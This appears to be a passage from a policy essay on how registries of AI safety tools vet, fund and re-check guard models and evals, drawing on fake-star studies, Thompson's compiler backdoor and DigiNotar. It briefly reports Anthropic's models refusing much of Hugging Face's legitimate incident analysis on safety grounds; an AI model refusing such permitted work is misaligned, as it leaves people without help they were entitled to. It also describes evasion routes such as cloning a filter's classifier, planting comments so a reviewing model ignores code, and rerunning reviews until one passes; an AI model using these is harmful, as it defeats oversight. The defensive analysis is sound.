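All these records concern code, but a guard model can also fail by approving a whole class of harmful prompts. In some cases, such a failure could probably get a CVE number. CVE-2019-20634 is a precedent, covering a way to get malicious e-mails past a filter from the security company Proofpoint. Attackers could use the scores in the filter's e-mail headers to build a copy of its machine-learning classifier, then practise on the copy until they knew what would get through.

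That record describes a method that others can repeat and the company can try to block. An ordinary missed prompt is harder to treat as a flaw, because every guard misses some. WildGuard, one of the better models in Young's comparison, let through about a fifth of the harmful prompts. A CVE record for those misses would never close, and every other guard would need a similar record.

Many cases fall between a flaw and a known limit. Suppose SafeLab's guard-2 approves almost any threat written in Welsh. An attacker could easily exploit this, but SafeLab might reply that it never claimed to cover Welsh. Such cases are much easier to decide if the listing includes the languages the guard supports.

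Even if the flaw had a CVE number, most users would get no warning, because scanners look for package names and versions, and guard-2's weights are not a package. If SafeLab retrained the model to understand Welsh, it might give the new model a different name, so users of the old one would see no update to install.

In practice, people mostly report such problems on the project's own pages. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a classifier to find 312,868 posts about security in AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. Only 320, about 0.1%, were linked to a CVE number. Most of the others probably didn't need one. About 13% of the posts the researchers checked by hand were not about security, and many more were about crashes and incompatible software. But a few were the kind of report that has no other place to be filed, such as one about attacks that a detector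 from the security company Protect AI missed. The researchers also found few concrete fixes for problems with models themselves, whereas a flaw in a dependency often had an obvious one.

### What AI-specific databases cover

Hugging Face model pages show warnings from outside scanners, including Protect AI's and JFrog's. Protect AI publishes its results in a database called Insights, which covers three kinds of threat: files that run code when a program loads them, hidden changes to a model's structure that make it misbehave on certain inputs, and unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model. None of these categories covers a failure like guard-2's inability to recognise a threat in Welsh.

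The database is incomplete. By April 2025 it held results for 1.4 million repositories, while Hugging Face now has more than two million models. If a model has no warning, either the scanner found nothing or nobody has scanned it. Users need to know which, and they could if every model page showed the date of its last scan.

People also keep using models after a warning appears. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 models that Insights had flagged by January 2026, and found 3,757 of them (22%) in the code of 5,040 repositories.

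A reference shows only that a model's name appears in a file, not that anyone was harmed. The most common name, with 976 of the 21,313 references, belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A name could also appear in a comment or in a list of models to avoid. The search also missed programs that assemble a model's name while running. The true number of projects using flagged models could therefore be higher or lower.

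Nguyen and colleagues then traced what the code did with each name in a smaller set of 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way they judged could trigger the flaw. In 261 of these, it omitted or switched off an available safeguard. This is better evidence of risk, though some of the code may be safe in practice. For example, PyTorch has blocked most such attacks by default since version 2.6, so code that omits the safeguard is still protected from them if the user has a recent version.

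The file can do harm only if it contains malicious code and someone runs the program with the safeguards off. The study shows that many programs would load a flagged file without any check, but it doesn't show that any of them did damage. The flags come from an automatic scanner, and some are probably wrong.

A flaw in one of the flagged models, which classifies text as positive or negative, could spread widely. Nguyen and colleagues found the model in 449 repositories and 82 web applications on Hugging Face. Other developers had made 24 new models from it, and only four used the safer safetensors format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so their users might see no warning even if the flaw remained.

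The warnings probably go unread because they are on the model's page, which a developer might look at only once, before writing the code. After that, the program fetches the model by name, and nobody has a reason to return to the page. Python and npm users can run tools that check their installed packages against lists of known flaws, but the researchers found no equivalent that warns when a program loads a flagged model.

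### When a registry's source closes

A registry can also publish out-of-date information because its source has stopped. The OECD says in the catalogue's FAQ that it uses Papers with Code to find new metrics, which measure how trustworthy an AI system is. That site used to link research papers to their code and keep tables of the best results on each benchmark.

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in late July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, the live tables and the interface that let other programs fetch the data are gone. CodeSOTA has an interest in saying the old site is gone because it wants to replace it, but the new site's founder agrees that nobody maintains the original.

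That founder is Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, who launched a revival at a slightly different address, paperswithcode.co, in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results a week later. AI agents read the papers and build the tables, and Niels wrote at the launch that "for now I'm the one verifying results". The new site may become a good source, but its data and its way of checking them are different from the original site's.

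The OECD's FAQ still describes the import from Papers with Code in the present tense and doesn't mention either change. If the OECD's software still looks for the old site, the catalogue has probably received no new metrics from there since July 2025, though the entries already imported would look the same as before. If the two-year removal rule applies to those entries, a metric last updated that month could stay until July 2027. The OECD may have switched to another source without updating the FAQ, but readers can't tell.

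### How registries can keep warnings current

Each listing should have a "last checked" date for known flaws, separate from the date when somebody last edited the page, and should name the version and sources checked. "No known flaws in version 0.10.0, checked on 5 December 2026 in OSV and the CVE List" is more useful than "no known flaws". A program can run the check every day, because OSV lets other software query its data. If a query to a source fails, the date for that source shouldn't change. With a separate date for each source, the OECD could have noticed within days that Papers with Code was gone.

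The registry should use several sources, since each of those in the Guardrails AI cases was late or incomplete. OSV entries list the other identifiers for the same flaw, so a program can usually combine the records without counting one flaw three times. When two sources disagree on severity, the registry should show both scores and say who gave each. For advice on what to install, it should follow the link to the maintainers' own notice, which is likely to be newer than the copies. If the maintainers have abandoned the tool, the listing should say so and warn that a fix may never come.

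The registry could publish its own notices about blind spots in guard models. For example, a notice could include the result that guard-2 approved 41 of 50 threats in Welsh, along with the test date and the model's hash. The registry should tell SafeLab first and keep the exact prompts private, because publishing them would help attackers. Users could then add a second filter for Welsh without waiting for a decision on whether the problem should get a CVE number.

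Alerts also need to reach people who installed the tool months ago and won't return to its page. A registry that only links to tools has no record of who they are, but it can offer e-mail alerts and a feed that other programs can read. It should send alerts only for versions people are likely to have, and only when there is something for them to do, since people soon stop reading daily warnings. Warnings about malicious releases need to go out sooner than CVE records do. For Guardrails AI 0.10.1, an alert based on the researchers' first reports could have gone out the same evening, more than three weeks before the CVE record.

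Hosting hubs can do more, because many programs download models through the hub's own software. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this software warn users, or ask for approval, when a program requests a flagged model. The warning would reach the person running the program even if they had never seen the model's page. Nobody is watching the screen when automated systems run, so they would need a different rule, such as stopping the download until someone approves it.

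## What do curators reward, and who pays them?

Many curators begin with popular tools because they don't have time to examine them all. The OECD, for example, automatically imports GitHub projects that have enough stars and forks. But stars take only one click to give, and developers can buy them.

### Bought stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) searched a record of public activity on GitHub from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of fake stars. Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100 and promise quick delivery, which leaves traces. Some stars come from throwaway accounts that star one project, do at most one other thing there that day and are never active again. Others come from groups of accounts that keep starring the same projects at about the same time. The researchers looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and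 10 projects in which each project got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

The researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Some were on innocent projects, probably because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore concluded that a project had run a campaign only if, in at least one month, it got more than 50 suspected fake stars and these were more than half of that month's total. Suspected fake stars also had to make up more than 10% of all the project's stars. This left 18,617 projects with a total of 3.8 million suspected fake stars.

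Nobody can tell for certain whether a particular star is fake, but two checks support the method. About 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, and it also found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. These checks are better evidence that the method detects malware than that it detects a start-up buying a few hundred stars, since GitHub has less reason to delete the start-up's project.

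Most of the deleted projects had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were malware in disguise. About 30% of a random sample of the surviving projects were spam or malware. Across all the surviving projects they read, AI was the largest category after spam. Many of the AI projects were research code or start-ups' products, which are also the kinds of projects a registry of AI safety tools draws on.

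Fake stars do little to attract real ones. If a project gets 1% more fake stars in a month, the researchers' model predicts about 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and about 0.04% fewer after that. A 1% increase in real stars predicts 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much as the same increase in fake stars. These are correlations, and a maintainer who buys stars may also run a worse project in other ways.

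The effect fades within two months, but that does little to protect a registry that imports projects by star count. Suppose it lists every safety tool with at least 500 stars, and a start-up with 300 buys 200 more. The start-up needs to be over the threshold only on the day of the import, and the listing can then stay up for years. It could also escape the researchers' test by buying 40 stars a month for five months, because it would never get more than 50 in one month. If the registry instead ranks 1,000 projects by stars and takes the top 100, each project that buys its way in also pushes an honest one out.

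Looking for fast-growing projects would be worse. One in six projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had run a fake star campaign at some point. GitHub's Trending page was much harder to manipulate. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with such campaigns appeared in the partial archive of the page that the researchers checked.

Few of these projects are used in other people's software. Only 229 were linked to published packages, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Socket, a security company that took part in the research, found packages with suspected campaigns in 283 of about two million customer software inventories, or roughly one in 7,000. Counting the projects that depend on a tool would therefore give curators a better measure of popularity, although a new or specialised tool may have none.

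Stars can still show that people have noticed a tool, but not whether anyone maintains it, and they rarely fall when maintenance stops. LLM Guard, a set of filters for the inputs and outputs of language models, had 1,665 stars in mid-May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that the tool's last release was that month and that it is now archived, but by October 2026 it had about 3,200 stars. Nothing suggests that any of these were fake. A registry that ranked tools by stars would have moved LLM Guard up while it was going out of date.

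### Scores and badges

A curator can also show a security score. The best-known comes from Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, the industry group that released the model signing tool. Scorecard scores a project's repository from 0 to 10 on each of more than a dozen practices and combines the results into a weighted average. It checks, for example, whether someone other than the author approved recent changes, whether the project pins its dependencies and whether it tells people how to report a flaw.

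Some of these practices would have stopped attacks described earlier. LiteLLM's leaders blamed the March 2026 theft partly on running Trivy without pinning its version. But a high total score is weak evidence that a package has few flaws. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) compared Scorecard results for npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported. Its models explained only 9 to 12% of the variation in that number, and packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities. This is probably because well-run projects tend to have more users, so more people look for flaws in them, and because the projects are more likely to publish the flaws that are found.

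A project can also raise its score without becoming safer. Scorecard gives full marks for maintenance to a project with about one commit a week over the past 90 days, even if the commits only fix punctuation. Two people can pass the review check by approving each other's changes without reading them, but a careful maintainer who works alone fails it. A project also gets marks for publishing an address for security reports, even if nobody reads them.

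The same foundation offers a Best Practices badge, which relies largely on maintainers' answers to a questionnaire. For example, the project's website must explain how to get the software, report bugs and contribute. These instructions help newcomers but are little evidence of security. Scorecard gives marks for having the badge, so the badge and the Scorecard score are not independent evidence.

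Like depscope's health score for garak, the Scorecard total and the badge don't measure whether a safety tool works. A curator should show the individual results that matter most instead of the total. For example, a warning that a project's workflows run strangers' code with the project's permissions is more useful than an average of 7.2. Scorecard checks for this, and it is the kind of mistake that let attackers into TanStack.

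### Who pays for the registries?

ROOST gets its money partly from companies whose tools it lists. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* names ROOST's founding partners as OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and four philanthropic organisations. By its launch in February 2025, ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, though Tech.eu doesn't report how much each partner gave. Surman and Bdeir's *ROOST*, written for Mozilla, presents the backers' "vested stake in its success" as a strength. Mozilla had funded some of the early research.

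Three of the partners have guard models on ROOST's list: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Google's ShieldGemma and Roblox's RoGuard. ROOST also builds and maintains its own tools, including a rules engine called Osprey, which is on the list too.

There is no sign in the entry counts that ROOST favours its partners. The April 2026 copy of *awesome-safety-tools* lists Meta as the maker of nine entries, more than any other company, and Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* notes that Meta was not a partner at launch. Of the four partner companies, Google (including its Jigsaw unit) has six entries, Roblox three, and OpenAI and Discord one each, which together make up about a tenth of the roughly 110 entries.

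One entry does look like an exception for a partner. The list is for open-source tools, but it includes Google's Content Safety API, which the entry acknowledges is "not open source itself". The entry adds that the service can be used through Coop, one of ROOST's own tools. There is a good reason to include the API, since it helps find previously unknown images of child abuse and small platforms have few alternatives. But it is unclear whether ROOST would list a closed service from a company that gave it nothing.

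Inspect Evals, by contrast, was funded mainly by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The project began as a joint effort of AISI, the Vector Institute in Canada and a team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, which managed it under contract from January 2025. AISI's staff also use the evals, so it has reason to want them to work. It does have a stake in the rule that every eval on the Register must run on Inspect, AISI's own harness. The conflict is mild because the harness is free, but an equally good eval written for another harness can't get in without changes.

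Other lists have closer ties to the makers of the tools they include. Spisak, Greco and colleagues published an AI Alliance survey and list of open tools. The Alliance is an industry and academic group, and the contributors included staff of Meta, IBM, Red Hat and the start-up HydroX AI. At least four of the ten guardrail tools listed come from Meta or IBM. The contributors' employers appear at the top of the article, but the entry for Llama Guard doesn't mention Meta, so a reader who goes straight to it could miss the connection.

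OWASP, a nonprofit security organisation, lists open tools alongside commercial products in its solutions directory. HarmBench, a free research benchmark, appears near ZenGuard AI, which is listed as offering the "fastest low-latency GenAI guardrails". That wording reads like the vendor's own, and the entry includes no test to support it.

### Who owns the tools?

Even a careful curator can have trouble keeping track of who makes a tool, because larger companies have been buying the makers. The announcements for three of these deals make very different promises about open-source tools:

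| Maker | Buyer | Status of the deal | Promise about open tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026, and Promptfoo joined within a week | To keep building the open-source project |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Announced 28 April 2025, completed 22 July 2025 | None in either announcement |
| Lakera | Check Point | Announced 16 September 2025, with completion expected by the end of that year | None in the announcement |

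OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, and continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, went further in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promising to keep maintaining the open tools and supporting a range of AI providers and models. Promptfoo later said in a notice that the project keeps its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code.

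OpenAI has kept its promise so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new Promptfoo release on 25 October, more than seven months after the announcement. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own Evals product and recommended that users move to Promptfoo. This gives OpenAI more reason to maintain Promptfoo, but also more influence over how developers test AI systems, including its competitors' systems.

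In January 2024, Protect AI bought the company that made LLM Guard. It planned at the time to sell a version with more features alongside the free one (Protect AI, 2024). Palo Alto Networks later announced a deal with Protect AI (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) and then its completion (Palo Alto Networks, 2025), and both announcements are about a commercial platform called Prisma AIRS. The free version's last release came in May 2025, between the two announcements. *LLM Guard Is Archived* (Ben, 2026) reports that LLM Guard's repository became read-only on 9 July 2026.

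Ben's employer, Grepture, sells an alternative to LLM Guard, so it has an interest in making the risk sound urgent, but nobody disputes that LLM Guard was archived. The sale may not have caused the archiving, since releases stopped before the deal closed and many free projects end without a change of owner. Palo Alto Networks had not promised to keep LLM Guard going, which users could have taken as a reason to plan for a replacement.

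Check Point (2025) also described plans for its own platform. Lakera mainly sells a commercial service, so its customers depend on a contract, and the lack of a promise about free tools matters less to them.

There have been other sales. Agent Security Index reports that Zscaler owns the red-teaming company SPLX, Anaconda owns Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode. It prints the owner's name in brackets after the tool's, which takes almost no space. At the end of April 2026, ROOST's list still didn't name an owner for Promptfoo, although it names the makers of many other tools. A reader comparing Promptfoo with gpt-oss-safeguard wouldn't have learned from it that both belonged to one of ROOST's founding partners.

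### The case for a conflict of interest

The argument that company funding biases a registry has five premises:

1. The curator depends on money from companies.
2. Those companies make tools that the curator may list or label.
3. A good listing is valuable to them, or a bad one is costly.
4. The registry's rules leave the curator room for judgement.
5. People tend to favour those they depend on, even when they mean to be fair.

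If all five are true, the registry will probably treat its funders' tools better than it should.

ROOST clearly fits the first two. The third applies less strongly to a plain list of links. Developers will hear about OpenAI's guard model without ROOST's help, so the entry is worth little to OpenAI, though a small competitor would lose more if its tool were left out. The fourth depends on what the registry does. A list that accepts nearly everything can't favour anyone much. A registry that tests guard models is more useful, but the conflict of interest is also more serious, because the registry has to choose the prompts, settle disputed labels and decide how prominently to show a failure.

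Suppose a registry tests ten guards, and the one from its largest funder misses 40% of threats in Welsh. The curator could help the funder without falsifying anything, by deciding that Welsh is too minor to report, giving the funder six months to fix the problem before publishing, or reporting only an average across 30 languages. Each decision would be defensible on its own. Readers could detect the favour only if they knew that a competitor had received a warning for the same failure.

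The fifth premise has good support in other fields. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. AI safety registries are not paid inspectors, so the result may not fully apply to them. Nobody seems to have studied whether any of them favours its funders, and the entries on ROOST's list don't show a clear bias.

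We can't settle the question from the entries alone, because they don't show which tools ROOST turned down. But people propose additions through pull requests on GitHub, so a researcher could compare how often ROOST accepts partners' tools and other tools, how long each kind waits, and whether the descriptions differ in tone. With only 11 entries from partner companies, this would reveal a large bias but probably not a small one.

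### Expertise, money and open code

Defenders of company funding can make the strong reply that the companies have the money and know the subject best. Google, Meta and Roblox have years of experience with harmful content on a scale that few universities see, and a registry that refused their help would know less and might have no budget. A registry that depends mainly on one small government contract can run short of engineers, as Arcadia Impact has.

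Open code also lets outsiders check the tools, whoever pays for the list. This works fairly well for a harness. If Promptfoo started scoring OpenAI's models too generously, a competitor could run the same answers through an older version and publish the difference. Outside checking works less well for a guard model, because nobody can check its weights by reading them. Open code also doesn't show why a curator left a tool out.

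TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a newsletter commentary on the sale, argues that Promptfoo's neutrality was its main attraction. By default, an OpenAI model grades the results of Promptfoo's red-teaming tests. The choice of judge can change the ranking of models with similar scores, as earlier sections described, so anyone comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's should use at least one judge from another company. Neither the commentary nor the default setting shows that the OpenAI judge favours OpenAI.

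Open code also lets someone continue a tool after its owner stops. Another developer has published *llm-guardrails-maintained*, a copy of LLM Guard, and promises to maintain it actively. But people who type the old installation command still get the archived version, and those who find the new one have to decide whether to trust a stranger with every prompt their users send. TinyFish similarly argues that anyone can copy Promptfoo's code, but not its 248 contributors or its adoption by large companies.

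### Why registries add more than they re-check

Much of the work behind open tools is unpaid. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company whose business was paying maintainers, 60% of the maintainers who answered were unpaid. Curators often work under similar conditions, though there seems to be no survey of them. The best evidence is Arcadia Impact's funding request, which shows what it costs to maintain a registry and which work gets dropped when money is short.

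For September to November 2025, the project expected £53,000 from the UK AI Security Institute. That was enough for 1.2 full-time staff, down from 1.5, partly because the new contract's value included sales tax. The project asked other donors for $50,000 and received the full amount, bringing its expected budget to £90,000, enough for about three staff. At that rate, a year's work would cost £360,000, or about £4,000 for each of the 90 evals.

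This suggests that a well-funded registry can afford re-checking. At £4,000 per tool, re-checking the 18 AI safety and red-teaming tools on ROOST's list would cost about £72,000 a year, less than 2% of ROOST's average yearly budget. Testing a guard model is different work from maintaining an eval, so the real cost could be two or three times higher, but that would still be a small share of the budget. A volunteer list with no budget couldn't pay for this.

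Besides lacking money, registries measure and reward the wrong work. Arcadia Impact aimed to respond to proposed changes and bug reports within three days, but it had no comparable target for re-checking evals that nobody had complained about. When staff time ran short, it said it could not do preventive work. The volunteers who wrote in support of the funding request mostly praised the quick reviews of their submissions.

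Growth is also easy to advertise. The request, for example, describes Inspect Evals as the largest central collection of open evals. Removing 20 broken evals would improve the collection but reduce the total its curators could advertise.

A registry that plans only for new submissions will fall behind even if their number stays constant, because re-checking listed tools takes more time as the registry grows. Suppose a registry adds 120 tools a year and spends two hours checking each one, or 240 hours a year. If every listed tool then needs an hour of re-checking a year, re-checking will also take 240 hours a year after two years, when 240 tools are listed, and 600 hours a year after five.

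AI makes this harder because it reduces the work of writing a submission more than the work of judging one. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones, many of them written with AI. Registries don't usually pay for submissions, but a listing can help someone's career or company. Automatic checks like those at Inspect Evals can reject incomplete forms with little effort, but they don't show whether whoever wrote a plausible eval understands it well enough to fix it next year.

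Curators can add only as many tools as they have time to re-check. In the example above, a registry with 480 hours a year could accept 120 tools a year for two years. After that, it would have to remove old tools, accept fewer new ones or find more help. Most registries would probably prefer to keep growing and let the checks lapse, so they should at least publish how many entries they added, re-checked and removed each year.

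### Disclosure, paid review and independent funding

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Each listing should include the tool's maker and current owner, and indicate whether either funds the registry. For example, Promptfoo's entry could read "owned by OpenAI, a founding partner of ROOST". ROOST's partners are already public, but few people who want a red-teaming tool will look them up first. The curator needs to check owners regularly, since the sales described above all happened within about two years.

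Disclosure should cover the people involved as well as their employers. In its funding request, Arcadia Impact mentions that one of its engineers was also doing contract work for Anthropic. This openness is a good example because it would let the project give any decision affecting Anthropic to another engineer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes outside groups' evaluations of its models, includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A registry could use similar rules for reviewers, such as requiring someone who has left a tool's maker to wait a year before reviewing that tool.

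But readers of a disclosure learn only that bias is possible, not how much to adjust for it. Someone who needs a guard model quickly may have no better source.

Paid review could bring in money from the companies that benefit from listings. But a developer who chooses and pays the reviewer can hire a more lenient one next time. The experiment in Gujarat tested a remedy. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors reported much more truthfully under these rules, and the factories reduced their pollution.

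A registry could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a shared fund, and the registry would assign the reviewer and publish the result whether or not the developer liked it. A second reviewer could repeat one test in ten. The fee would have to depend on the developer's income, because a £2,000 fee that is trivial for Google would keep out a student with a better tool. The registry should never charge for the listing itself or for a higher position in search results. Agent Security Index has a section for vendors, as many directories do, and readers of such sites should check whether they state clearly what vendors can buy.

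Funding that doesn't depend on listings is better still, and how long it lasts matters as well as where it comes from. A registry that must renew its contract every three months has more reason to avoid upsetting its funder than one that already has four years of money. ROOST's early fundraising may therefore give it more freedom than Inspect Evals had in 2025, even though ROOST's funders have more at stake. This advantage will shrink as the four years run out and ROOST has to raise more. ROOST could keep some of that freedom by limiting each company's share of its budget, so that it could still pay its staff if any one company stopped funding it.

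## Who checks the registry itself?

Trusting a tool because a registry has vetted it makes sense only if the registry vets tools well. So someone has to check the registry, and someone has to check that checker. Suppose a hospital uses dose-check, Dana's eval on combining medicines, because the Inspect Evals Register lists it. The Register accepted it partly because Claude had reviewed the code. Anthropic tests Claude with evals, and somebody has to check those too. The chain of checks can go on forever, return to where it started, or stop at someone everybody else has to trust without checking.

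Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades, and they have a partial answer to it.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is a program that turns source code, which people can read, into a file a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how to hide a back door in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading the source.

The attack has three parts. The first is a program that produces an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra code its author wants to include.

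The second depends on the C compiler being written in C. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to understand a new symbol, \v, for a vertical tab. The programmer writes the tab's numeric code, 11, into the source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the running compiler already contains the number and will copy it into every new version it compiles.

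In the third part, Thompson used the same trick for an attack. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password as well as the correct one. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and reinserted both additions whenever anyone compiled it. Then he removed both from the source. Someone reading the source would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding the compiler from it would restore the back door.

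Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody can meet that standard, since it would also rule out other people's assemblers and hardware.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of programming notes, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor. If so, the victims were lucky, much like the engineer who found the xz backdoor.

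### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. In the simplest case, the checker has a suspect compiler, the source code it supposedly came from, and an unrelated compiler that can also handle that source:

1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler. The result should be identical to the suspect compiler. If it isn't, something such as a timestamp is changing the output, and the checker has to fix that first. A compiler with a back door can pass this step.
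2. Compile the same source with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, which will differ from the suspect one byte for byte but should behave the same way.
3. Use the new compiler to compile the source again.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The suspect compiler doesn't run in steps 2 and 3, so it can't put anything into the result. If the source describes the suspect compiler accurately, the new compiler should turn that source into a file identical to the suspect compiler. A mismatch means that the suspect compiler contains something the source doesn't, or that one of the method's assumptions is false, such as the assumption that the two compilers interpret the language in the same way.

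Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, extends the method to compilers built with an earlier version, gives a formal proof, and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate back door and GCC, which is widely used in industry.

The second compiler can be slow, and it can even contain a back door of its own, as long as that back door doesn't affect this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a second compiler written by different people, or one that existed before the suspect compiler did.

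The method doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If someone wrote a back door into the source, both routes would reproduce it and the files would still match. A reviewer still has to read the source, but can be confident that it describes the program people run.

Wheeler expected that few people would run the test themselves. Trusted organisations could run it and publish the hashes of the files they had checked, and anyone who distrusted those organisations could ask another one or run the test. This is useful for registries because each doubter can choose a different second checker, so the chain of checkers doesn't have to end in an authority that everyone accepts.

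### When do two checkers count as two?

Two checkers who agree can replace one final authority only as far as their errors are independent. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of malicious evals. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same one only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, the chance that both miss is

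p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Out of 1,000 malicious evals, one reviewer would let through 100, two independent reviewers 10, and these two 55.

Checkers are often less independent than they look. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

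Language models often share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

Agreement is also much stronger evidence in Wheeler's test than in a review. Two compiled files can differ in millions of places, so an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A reviewer mostly answers "pass" or "block", and two careless reviewers will often agree on "pass". Registries can make agreement between reviewers stronger evidence by asking for something specific, such as a model's score on the eval or a list of every web address the code contacts.

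### A second reviewer for the Inspect Evals Register

Claude, a model made by Anthropic, reviews submissions to the Inspect Evals Register, and people also run the submitted evals on Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that Claude has passed or blocked any eval to Anthropic's advantage. It also has little opportunity to do so, because its review doesn't cover how well any model scores. But nobody has measured whether its reviews are biased, so users can't rule it out.

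The maintainers could easily test Claude for favouritism by writing pairs of evals that are identical except that one is described as exposing a weakness in Claude and the other as exposing the same weakness in a competitor's model. If Claude blocked the two kinds equally often over a few hundred pairs, there would be little reason to worry about such favouritism.

Shared blind spots seem more likely than favouritism, and a second reviewer from another developer would help with some of them. An attacker whose comment gets Claude to ignore a piece of code would need it to work on the second model too. The second model might also read code that Claude refuses. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026, it first asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attacker's commands. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that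 they refused much of the work on safety grounds. The company then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Evals of hacking ability contain similar material, so a registry that depends on one company's model could have trouble reviewing them.

A second model wouldn't settle whether an eval works, since neither model has to run it. It would also block more good submissions. If either model could block a submission, and each independently blocked 5% of good ones by mistake, almost 10% of good submissions would be held up until their authors fixed something or appealed. For a registry with little staff time, running each eval once in an isolated environment would probably add more than a second model's review of the code, because a test run would fail for different reasons than the first model's review.

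To measure how much a second model adds, the Register could submit 100 evals with known faults and count how many both models miss. If each model missed 10 and their errors were independent, they would share about one miss. Eight shared misses would mean that the second model added little, since it caught only two of the 10 faults that the first missed.

Publishing override decisions would address a different weakness, the maintainers' power to waive Claude's blocks. A determined outsider can already find waivers one by one in submission comments. But in its guide, Inspect Evals doesn't ask maintainers to give a reason, and outsiders can't follow the appeals on Slack. A public table listing the eval, the original finding, who waived it and a one-sentence explanation would show users how often maintainers overrule the review and whether some authors benefit more than others. It wouldn't reveal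 dangerous evals that Claude approved, because those needed no waiver.

The table should include repeated reviews. Authors can restart the review with a comment, a feature meant for drafts and for failures outside their control. Language models don't always give the same answer when they review the same code twice. If Claude missed a fault in 10% of runs, an author who ran the same code five times would have a 41% chance of at least one pass. A human reviewer who saw all five results would be much harder to fool than one who saw only the last.

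### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, and almost every web browser trusted it. In 2011 it failed in that role, and the people who ran it kept quiet. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, and the browser accepts it if an authority on its list has signed it. Any authority on the list could vouch for any site.

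An intruder broke into DigiNotar's systems that summer and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the few authorities allowed to vouch for Google, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. By then someone had probably been reading Iranian users' e-mail for weeks.

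The public therefore took about seven weeks to find out, and the discovery depended on a second check that covered only a few sites. People with other browsers saw a normal, valid certificate. Outside auditors had certified DigiNotar, but that didn't help those users either. Browser makers removed the company from their lists within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

Browser makers and researchers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to include it. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates that lack these promises. Google, or the owner of any other website, can now watch the logs for certificates issued in its name.

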